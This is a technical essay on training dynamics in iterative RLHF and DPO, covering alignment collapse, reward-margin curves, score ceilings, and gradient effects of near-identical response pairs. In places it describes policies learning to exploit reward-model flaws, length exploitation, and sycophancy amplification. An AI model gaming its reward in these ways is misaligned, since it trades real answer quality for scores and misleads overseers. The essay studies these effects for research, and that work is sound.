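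Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a subtler form of this feedback, in which the policy's answers become the reward model's training data, so a change in the policy also changes the next reward model. They show that the full gradient of the policy's objective is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, plus a "parameter-steering term", which accounts for the effect of the policy's answers on the reward model's future weights. Standard iterative RLHF leaves out the second term. Training then pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. Even where retraining corrects it, the policy may already have moved to other answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

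They call the result alignment collapse, a loss of quality that can happen without mode collapse. For example, a policy could write a thousand different answers that all exploit the same flaw in the reward model. Mode collapse can also happen without a loss of quality, as when a policy always writes "Tide and Rye", which is a good answer. The two can occur together when the reward model overrates only a few answers.

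The remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, restores an approximation of the missing term by marking down answers that the reward model overrates and marking up those it underrates. One version finds these errors by consulting the source of the true preferences. Another avoids consulting that source by comparing the reward model before and after its latest update. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated.

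Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidates, the script picked the one with the highest score, corrected or uncorrected, and the policy trained on it. A frozen copy of a similar Llama model replaced human judges. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to true preferences won 63% of comparisons against standard training. The other version won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

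The first result shows that the correction can work when the reward model's errors are known, but in practice they are unknown. Developers could use only the version that needs less computation, and its advantage is small. The setup also made collapse more likely, because the researchers trained only the final layer of the reward model. In their smaller experiments, alignment collapse was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model could substantially improve standard training without any correction.

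## Why the margin rises before it falls

Cha and Cho recorded the margin's rise and fall while training small language models from the SmolLM2 family. Their judge, which they call an oracle, was a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters. They had trained it on text that a larger model wrote at a low sampling temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. The oracle therefore gave high probability to a narrow range of typical text.

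Each of the 2,000 rounds produced 64 pairs of continuations of the prompt "The", with up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) per continuation. In each pair, the chosen continuation was the one to which the oracle assigned higher probability. Cha and Cho then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.7$. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

Cha and Cho plot the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin between them, and accuracy on fresh pairs over the run. Both rewards rise at first, but the chosen reward rises faster, so the margin widens. The margin then drops and accuracy collapses, which they attribute to mode collapse.

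Cha and Cho saw the same pattern when they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses the judge's score directly instead of preference pairs. The mean reward generally rose throughout. The standard deviation of the reward rose at first and then fell sharply, at about the point where the model began repeating the same few high-reward sentences. The reversal therefore cannot be peculiar to the DPO loss. In both runs, the scores of the policy's own answers first spread out and then bunched together.

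### Which reward the curves show

Cha and Cho do not say whether "reward" in the DPO plots means the oracle's score or the implicit reward. They used the TRL library, and the four quantities they plot match the four that Hugging Face lists for its DPO trainer, all of which come from the implicit reward. The accuracy curve almost certainly comes from the implicit reward too, because the oracle chose the winners, so its scores would always agree with the labels and accuracy could not collapse.

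The rise in both rewards does not settle the matter, because either kind of reward would rise. For the oracle's score this is obvious. For the implicit reward, consider its average over answers that the policy has just written:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With a fixed reference, this average starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses can therefore both rise on fresh pairs, even though DPO on a fixed dataset often lowers both.

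How far the result generalises also depends on which text the oracle scores highly. A language model gives its highest probabilities to predictable text, including repetition, so labels based on probability reward the policy for becoming repetitive. Cha and Cho addressed this in the PPO runs by setting a threshold of 8.4636 on a ten-point reward and reflecting anything above it back down, so that a raw reward of 10 became 6.93. The threshold was the 90th percentile for the oracle's own text. With the scaling factor of 0.5 that they give as an example, it corresponds to an average probability of about 72% per token, which is very predictable writing. They describe no such correction for the DPO labels. A run with a judge that penalised repetition might have collapsed later, or onto different text.

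### A policy with only two scores

A toy calculation, which is not from Cha and Cho, reproduces the shape of the curves. Suppose the judge gives 1 to a good bakery name and 0 to anything else. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are good, starting at 1%. If the script draws two answers at random, their scores differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Any difference is exactly one point, so this is also the average score gap.

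The tilted policy weights each answer by an extra factor of $e^{tr}$, where $t$ is the total tilt since the start of training. If the loop resets its reference, each exact round adds $1/\beta$ to $t$. The odds of a good answer start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of $e^t$.

The implicit margin follows from the same formula. Measured against the initial policy, a good answer's implicit reward exceeds a bad one's by $\beta t$, and two answers with equal scores have equal implicit rewards. The average implicit margin is therefore $\beta t$ times the average score gap. With $\beta = 0.7$, as in Cha and Cho's run:

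| Tilt $t$ | Good answers | Average score gap | Average implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Nearly every pair consists of two bad answers at the start and two good ones at the end. The policy often produces one of each only in between. The score gap peaks at a tilt of 4.6, when half the answers are good, and the implicit margin peaks slightly later, at a tilt of 5.0, when 60% are good. The two curves are so similar that readers cannot tell from the shape of Cha and Cho's plot which quantity it shows.

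The average scores of chosen and rejected answers follow the same pattern as in the experiment. The chosen average climbs from 0.02 to 0.58 at a tilt of 4, while the rejected average reaches only 0.13. After that the chosen average has little room left to rise. By a tilt of 8 it is above 0.99, and the rejected average has risen to 0.94.

Accuracy rises and falls with the share of pairs whose scores differ. Suppose the policy ranks all of those pairs correctly and the rest are ties. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives ties half credit, so accuracy would be 73% at a tilt of 4 and 53% at a tilt of 8. The strict rule in TRL gives ties no credit, so accuracy would be 46% and 6%.

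On fresh pairs, the reward margin can fall while the model improves. Between tilts of 6 and 8, the score gap falls by four fifths while the share of good answers rises from 80% to 97%. Hugging Face's documentation says that a rising margin indicates an improving model, which is reasonable only for a fixed set of pairs.

Whether a run gets past the peak depends on the total tilt it can reach. With a fixed reference and scores of 0 and 1, the penalised objective at $\beta = 0.7$ has its optimum at a tilt of 1.4, well before the peak. DPO can go further when the judge labels pairs without noise, because it then has no finite optimum. In the PPO runs, the reward went up to 8.46 rather than 1. This is equivalent to a tilt of up to 12 on the two-score scale, enough to cover the margin's full rise and fall.

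The two-score curve is symmetric as a function of tilt, so the gap takes as long to disappear as it took to build. If the gap in a real run falls much more abruptly than it rises, the curve doesn't explain why, and something else must be speeding up the fall. One possible cause is that DPO ignores the size of the score gap and keeps pushing on pairs that the judge barely separates.

### From two scores to many

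Most judges give more than two scores, but the argument carries over. Let $\bar r_t$ be the average score at tilt $t$. Each answer's probability changes at the rate $\pi_t(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r_t)$, so answers above the average gain and answers below it lose. Multiplying by the score and summing over answers gives

$$\frac{d\bar r_t}{dt} = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r_t\big)\,r(y) = \operatorname{Var}_t(r).$$

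The average score grows at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. In the two-score case the variance is $p(1-p)$, so growth is slow at first, fastest at $p = 0.5$ and slow again near the end.

The rule is a special case of a result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which covers any measurable trait $g$ of the answers, such as length or flattery. In the present notation,

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_0\big(g,\, e^{tr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{tr}\big]},$$

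where the subscript 0 refers to the initial policy. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with large values of $e^{tr}$, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. If repetitive sentences score well with an oracle like Cha and Cho's, tilting makes the policy more repetitive.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, connect the variance to pairs of answers:

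$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy. The average squared score gap is thus exactly twice the variance. For scores between 0 and 1, it follows that the average gap itself lies between $2\operatorname{Var}(r)$ and $\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(r)}$, so neither can vanish without the other.

To find out when the variance rises, differentiate it in turn:

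$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{Var}_t(r) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(r-\bar r_t)^3\big].$$

The right-hand side measures the skew of the scores. It is positive when most answers are mediocre and a few are much better, as when an early policy occasionally writes a good bakery name, and negative when most answers are good and a few are much worse. The spread of scores therefore grows while good answers are rare and shrinks once bad answers are rare. If a model already answers well before preference training, its margin may fall from the start.

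Even a judge that ranks every pair of answers correctly trains a policy slowly if its rewards for that policy's answers vary little. Razin and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is proportional to $\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward under the initial policy, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the bound ten times larger. They also show that one reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's badly. In a long loop, the two policies may be the same model at different rounds.

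### Why the fall needs a ceiling

A lack of positive skew can keep the spread from rising without making it fall. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, which has zero skew, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting by $t$ moves the mean to $\mu + t\sigma^2$ and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged. As $t$ increases, the average score keeps rising at a constant rate and the score gap stays the same.

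The size of the gap depends on how the script picks the pair. If it takes the best and worst of $n$ answers, the average gap is a constant times $\sigma$. Engineers use the same constant in factory quality control to estimate a standard deviation from the range of a few measurements. A University of York table gives the constant as 1.128 for two samples and 2.847 for eight.

SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of statistical software documentation, gives the formula for the constant, and it contains the two-score calculation. Pick any threshold $s$ and call an answer good if it scores above $s$. If $p(s)$ is the share of good answers, a group of $n$ includes both kinds with probability $1 - p(s)^n - (1-p(s))^n$. Adding up this probability over all thresholds gives the average distance between the best and worst scores:

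$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}-\text{worst}] = \int \Big[1 - p(s)^n - \big(1-p(s)\big)^n\Big]\,ds.$$

This holds for any distribution of scores. SAS gives the version for the normal distribution.

During training every $p(s)$ rises, and each threshold contributes most when half the answers lie above it. Low thresholds pass that point early and stop contributing, while higher ones take their place. With normally distributed scores there is always a higher threshold, so the total stays constant. When the scores have a maximum, eventually no higher thresholds remain and the gap shrinks to zero. The gap can also shrink if the upper tail thins out faster than a normal distribution's, but a maximum score is the simplest case and the usual one in practice.

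#### Ceilings in the judge

Many judges have a highest possible score, such as ten out of ten or every item on a checklist. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a self-play training method, uses the Bhatia-Davis inequality to show what this implies. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \le \mu(1-\mu).$$

For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, but at most 0.3 when the mean is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.99. Any policy that gets close to the top of the scale must lose spread, whatever the training method. *SCOPE* therefore favours tasks with a mean score near 0.5 and filters out those below 0.2 or above 0.8. This keeps the upper limit on the variance high but does not guarantee any variance, since answers that all score 0.5 have none.

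Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured such a ceiling. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, which compares each answer with others in its group. A smaller, frozen model scored groups of eight answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt. Of the 32,653 groups, 24.5% had eight identical scores. The shared score was at least 0.8, near the top of the scale, in 95.5% of those groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

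The average standard deviation of scores within a group fell by only 12%, from 0.073 around step 50 to 0.064 around step 700, but the training method counteracted the decline by updating the rubrics whenever the scores bunched together. In a comparison run that alternated between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule, the share of groups with identical scores was between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000.

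Chen and colleagues attribute the identical scores to rubrics that every answer now satisfies. Eight copies of one excellent answer would also get identical high scores, so the scores alone cannot establish this. Their method separates the two cases during training by checking whether the answers share most of their three-word sequences and are close in meaning. It attributes the identical scores to the rubric only if the answers are not this similar.

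#### Ceilings in the policy

The margin eventually falls even when the judge has no maximum score, provided the policy has a best answer. With the three bakery names, whose rewards are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95, the judge could give 1.50 to a better name, but the policy cannot produce one. Under exact rounds with resets at $\beta = 0.1$, the average gap between two random answers rises from 0.0214 to 0.0223 after one round and then falls to 0.001 by round 20.

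*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result for a policy whose answers are numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Repeated online DPO converges on a single response if the loop resets its reference each round. This is compatible with the constant gap above, because normally distributed answers need not have normally distributed scores. For example, if the score falls with the squared distance from one best number, that number has the maximum score and most of the variation is among low scores, so tilting shrinks the gap from the start.

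Whether a small gap implies mode collapse depends on the kind of ceiling. Under the two-score judge, a policy can reach the ceiling and stay varied. A judge that scores by likelihood, like Cha and Cho's oracle, allows less variety, because very few strings have close to the highest possible probability and a policy that approaches the ceiling has to concentrate on them.

### How the choice of pairs changes the curve

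Cha and Cho's script paired responses without looking for the largest score difference. Many other loops pair the best and worst of several answers, so the score gap takes longer to close. If each answer is scored as either good or bad, a group of eight contains both with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is good. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses the same formula for groups of sixteen and finds that 99.7% of them contain both when the model is right 70% of the time.

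The table compares random pairs with pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses. It also includes loops that keep a fixed good answer as the chosen response and take only the rejected response from the current policy.

| Tilt $t$ | Good answers | Gap, two random answers | Gap, best and worst of eight | Gap, fixed good answer and one fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
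| 2 | 7% | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Drawing eight answers leaves the peak at $p = 0.5$ but widens it into a plateau. At a tilt of 8, when 97% of answers are good, the gap is 0.23, compared with 0.06 for a random pair. When nearly all answers are good, a group of $n$ is about $n/2$ times as likely as a random pair to include a bad one. Since each unit of tilt divides the share of bad answers by about 2.7, the larger group delays the fall by $\ln(n/2)$ units, which is 1.4 for eight answers. Each further doubling of the group doubles the sampling compute but adds only another 0.7 units of delay.

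The policy can also change a lot during a plateau like this. From a tilt of 4 to a tilt of 6, the share of good answers more than doubles, but the gap between the best and worst of eight answers falls only from 0.97 to 0.83.

With a fixed chosen response, the gap falls from the beginning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes this case, in which the rejected responses improve with the model while the chosen responses stay the same. The initial rise in Cha and Cho's run therefore depends on drawing both responses from the policy. An early policy rarely produces the kind of good answer that a fixed dataset supplies for every pair.

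Whether the margin rises and falls cleanly also depends on the mix of prompts. Cha and Cho used one prompt, but most loops average over thousands, which differ in their initial share of good answers. In an example with two prompts, 1% of answers to the hard prompt are initially good, compared with half of answers to the easy one. At tilts of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the score gap for random pairs, averaged over the two prompts, is 0.26, 0.17, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.03. It falls, recovers and falls again because the easy prompt's gap is already shrinking before the hard prompt's gap peaks. A clean rise and fall is more likely when the prompts are similar in difficulty.

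### The same curve in reinforcement learning

GRPO is a separate check because it also depends on differences between scores, but it trains on whole groups instead of pairs. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, prompts that the model always or never solves provide no learning signal, and prompts of intermediate difficulty provide the most. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, in a simplified model of GRPO without label errors, the share of bad answers changes at each step in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. At $p = 0.97$, a step is about 4% as large as at $p = 0.5$. Under exact tilting, where the speed is $p(1-p)$, it would be 12%.

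In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) tracked the spread of rewards in real training runs of three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with groups of 4 and 16 answers. The variance of the rewards within a group stayed roughly level early in training and later fell. The share of prompts on which every answer received the same reward grew, most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. That model also moved furthest from its reference model, and its word choices showed the strongest signs of concentration.

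The margin in these runs began with a plateau rather than a marked rise. That would make sense if the models could already solve a fair share of the problems, since they would then start near the middle of the two-score curve. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the later thinning as the policy settling on fewer answers, and the drop in entropy supports this reading. But a maths problem has one correct result, so a model that reached it by many different routes would also receive identical rewards.

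The average reward in the same runs rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the slow start to momentum in the optimiser, which carries part of each weight update into the next. Two-score tilting produces a slow start without momentum whenever fewer than half of the initial answers are good, because the variance limits how fast the average can rise. Plotting the average reward against the spread of rewards over training would help to separate the two explanations. If variance is the cause, the average should rise fastest at about the point where the spread is widest.

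## What near-identical pairs do to the training signal

When the policy's answers bunch together, the judge gives the two responses in a pair nearly the same score. The DPO loss doesn't include these scores, so a small gap between them cannot directly weaken an update. The small gap matters if the two texts are also alike, which changes the gradient, or if the judge starts to pick the wrong winner, which changes the label.

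### A weight and a direction

Write $m$ for the implicit margin of a pair, so that the DPO loss on the pair is $-\ln\sigma(m)$. The slope of this loss in $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The margin in turn depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$ through the log-probabilities of the two responses, while the reference probabilities are constants. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(g_w - g_l\big)}_{\text{direction}}, \qquad g_w = \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \quad g_l = \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

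The weight lies between 0 and 1. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, because a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little loss left to remove. The direction makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the two responses are identical, $g_w$ equals $g_l$ and the direction is zero whatever the weight.

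An update can therefore vanish in two opposite situations, and the implicit margin tells them apart. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes a pair's own margin by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2.$$

If the direction is a tenth as long, the margin grows a hundred times more slowly. A near-identical pair whose margin starts at zero therefore stays close to zero, while a pair of clearly different responses can reach a margin so large that the pair has almost no weight.

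| | Well-separated pair | Near-identical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin (example) | 5 | 0.02 |
| Weight | 0.007 | 0.495 |
| Direction | ordinary length | very short |
| DPO loss | 0.007 | 0.683 |

If a loop resets its reference model to the current policy each round, every pair starts the round with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. If a pair's gradient is weak at the start of a late round, it must be because the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same.

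When pairs are too easy to tell apart, their weight shrinks instead. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes models trained on medical exam questions, with randomly chosen wrong options as the rejected responses. Around step 400, the DPO loss fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B. A loss of $\ell$ on a pair corresponds to a weight of $1-e^{-\ell}$, so the average weight was at most 6.4% and 3.0%. The two models finished 8 and 14 percentage points less accurate than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A model with some medical knowledge can quickly learn to reject arbitrary wrong answers, which is enough to explain the low point in the loss. The paper interprets the loss curve, which later rose to a plateau, as a sign of reward hacking followed by mode collapse. Llama-3.2-3B, which started with the least knowledge, did gain from the same kind of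 pairs, reaching 64% accuracy against 57% for supervised fine-tuning.

### When the direction cancels

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-rewarding training, in which one model writes and grades its own answers, fails because the chosen and rejected responses become so similar that their contributions to the gradient largely cancel. Over four rounds of training Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between the two responses' scores shrank ninefold. An outside model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores so that all rounds could be compared on one scale. Over the same rounds, the cosine similarity between the two responses' last-layer representations (the vectors from which the model predicts words) rose quickly.

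Their theorem links similarity to the gradient. It represents each response by one vector, $h_w$ or $h_l$, and states that

$$\|g_w - g_l\| \le C_{h_w,h_l}\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

The proof uses the straight line between the two vectors. Between its ends, the gradient can change by at most the line's length multiplied by the gradient's fastest rate of change along it, $C_{h_w,h_l}$. Wang and colleagues conclude that as the two vectors converge, the direction goes to zero, so the update vanishes and learning stagnates.

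The constant is a weak point because it depends on the pair. The proof shows it is finite for each pair but gives no single limit for all pairs and rounds. If the distance between two representations halves while the constant doubles, the bound stays the same. Wang and colleagues measured neither the constant nor the length of any gradient, so their results don't test the theorem directly.

Treating a response as one vector causes a bigger problem. A language model assigns probability one token at a time, with a separate hidden vector at each position, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are sums over tokens. When two responses first differ at some token, the model predicts both versions of that token from the same hidden vector $h$. Their gradients in the output layer differ by a vector of length $\sqrt2\,\|h\|$, however similar the two tokens are in meaning. Paraphrases can therefore have almost the same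 overall representation and still produce a sizeable difference between $g_w$ and $g_l$.

The conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Two unrelated 100-token responses together contribute 200 different token gradients to the direction, whereas two responses that differ in a single word contribute little more than two. If all token gradients were equally long and at right angles to each other, the direction for the near-identical pair would be a tenth as long, and its margin would grow a hundred times more slowly.

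A much smaller gradient doesn't necessarily lead to a smaller update. Many loops train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. If every gradient in a late round is a tenth as large as before, AdamW soon takes steps of almost the same size as it did earlier. The policy therefore keeps changing, and whether the small gradients point in similar directions matters more than their size.

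The ninefold shrinkage could also reflect worse labels, because the model chose the winners and GPT-4o-mini measured the gap. If the two answers in every pair differed by one point on GPT-4o-mini's scale and the model's choice agreed with GPT-4o-mini 95% of the time, the average gap would be $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. If agreement fell to 55%, the average gap would be $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$, a ninefold drop without any answers becoming more alike. The rising similarity suggests that the answers did converge, but worse labels may account for part of the fall.

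#### Win rates over the same rounds

If the training signal had vanished, the model should have stopped improving. Wang and colleagues tested the model after each round on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. In both, GPT-4o compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions and also reports a win rate adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries.

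| Rounds completed | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard score | Average length on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 | 1,324 |
| 1 | 10.99% | 13.29% | 6.7 | 1,567 |
| 2 | 15.71% | 17.00% | 7.7 | 1,789 |
| 3 | 17.08% | 17.54% | 9.4 | 1,865 |
| 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 | 1,882 |

The last round added 2.6 points to the AlpacaEval win rate, more than the round before it. The drop on Arena-Hard is well within the benchmark's margin of error of about ±1.3 points. All five models in the study, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, had a higher AlpacaEval win rate after the fourth round than after the third, although the smallest never regained its first-round score. Four rounds of narrowing pairs had not stopped these models from learning, but may have slowed them, since the same model did better when Wang and colleagues kept the responses further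 apart.

### How alike pairs can do harm

Wang and colleagues treat near-identical pairs as uninformative, while an older account treats them as misleading. In 2024, *AIPO* compared response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by many models, with pairs that Mistral-7B-Instruct had written itself. Log-probabilities are for the whole response, with the average per token in brackets.

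| Source of responses | Sentence similarity | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −361.5 (−1.140) | −461.1 (−1.927) |
| The policy itself | 0.86 | −107.8 (−0.268) | −110.4 (−0.271) |

The similarity scores are stronger evidence that the texts are alike than the matching log-probabilities are, because two groups of samples from one policy can have the same average log-probability even if the texts have nothing in common.

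When the policy was trained on its own answers instead of UltraFeedback's, with the same reward model ranking the responses, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.4% to 25.2% and its average answer length rose from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Further rounds made the answers even longer, which *AIPO* calls length exploitation. *AIPO* suggests that this happens because forcing the policy to separate very similar, high-probability responses produces an "overestimated gradient value".

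If this claim is about the size of the gradient, it conflicts with the formula, because similar texts shrink the direction term and the weight never exceeds 1. It makes more sense as a claim about proportion: the weight starts at 0.5 however small the score gap is, so the update can be too large for the difference in quality. *AIPO* did not measure this. It also did not vary similarity while keeping the source of the responses fixed, so a reward model that scores long answers higher could also explain the growth in length.

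*AIPO* proposes a remedy that changes the weight on each pair. Its loss multiplies $s_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is above zero. At the start of a round, the weight is therefore $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$ instead of 0.5. It is 0.73 when $\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 and 0.27 when it is −1, so the policy learns less from labels that contradict its own ranking. In iterative runs, this loss performed about as well as the alternatives while producing much shorter answers. However, it could speed up mode collapse, because it favours pairs whose chosen response was already the likelier one.

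#### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a DPO step does to each response separately. With $k = \eta\beta(1-\sigma(m))$,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx k\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx k\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ appears in both equations, so the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. This is called gradient entanglement. The example below uses a chosen gradient of length 1 and a rejected gradient of length 1.2, and varies the cosine of the angle between them. Changes are in multiples of $k$.

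| Cosine between the gradients | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Growth of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.44 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.84 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.36 | 0.28 |

As the gradients align, the margin grows more slowly, as Wang and colleagues' argument suggests, but the update can still move both responses' probabilities in the same direction. At a cosine of 0.9, training makes both responses less likely because the rejected gradient is longer. If the chosen gradient were longer, both would become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be longer.

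They tested the effect of shared wording by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the log-probability of the chosen response rose. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", it fell, and it fell further with a longer ending. Their analysis of pairs that differ by one word explains why. A training step raises the probability of the chosen word and leaves the words before it unchanged. The words after it lose probability because the step pushes down the same words in the rejected response. Over a long shared ending, these losses can outweigh the gain.

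However, the experiment does not fully match the equations. Yuan and colleagues report that the inner products in the runs with shared endings were too small to predict a fall in the chosen response's probability, yet it fell. They suggest that the equations, which describe one small step, are too rough an approximation. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

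*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a similar effect between separate texts. One training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of others with a similar meaning, while unrelated responses hardly changed. Over many pairs, these side effects interfered with one another. If "Tide & Rye" is the rejected response, lowering its probability will probably also lower that of "Tide and Rye".

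#### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability while the training loss also falls. It can happen with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. The update follows the difference between the two words' output vectors, so what the words share, including their negative meaning, largely cancels. What remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

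The same thing happened with full responses sampled from the policy. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the winner. Training cut the refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results were similar when they picked the winner between two refusals at random, so the damage did not depend on how the reward model ranked refusals. This setup is close to one round of an iterative loop whose policy has become uniform, and it shows that training on pairs of similar responses can undo the behaviour both responses share.

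To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors over all tokens of each response. Their similarity score, CHES, is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses gained log-probability when the score was low and lost more of it as the score rose. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusals no longer fell.

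Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the inner product of their final hidden vectors predicted displacement. The inner product resembles the last-layer similarity that Wang and colleagues tracked, so a rise in that similarity does not by itself show that pairs have become harmful.

Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, and *AIPO* reports that benchmark results improved while chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fell. But DPO does not control where the probability goes. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to the chosen response and 0.1 to the rejected one. If training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.001, the loss falls, but almost 0.3 of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair.

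Some of the probability lost by the chosen and rejected responses may go to the answers that are already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured this on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and of rejected responses by 26.35, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. In an iterative loop, that output is also the most likely to appear in the next round's pairs, so this displacement could contribute to mode collapse.

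### Later tests

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of this joint movement in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving, using each response's average log-probability per token as its score. The model ranked more than 94% of pairs correctly on unseen lists, but its own writing collapsed into repetitions of a meaningless token, "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tried collapsed in a similar way.

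A shift in the model's hidden vectors, nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses, caused the collapse. In four collapsing runs, it lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

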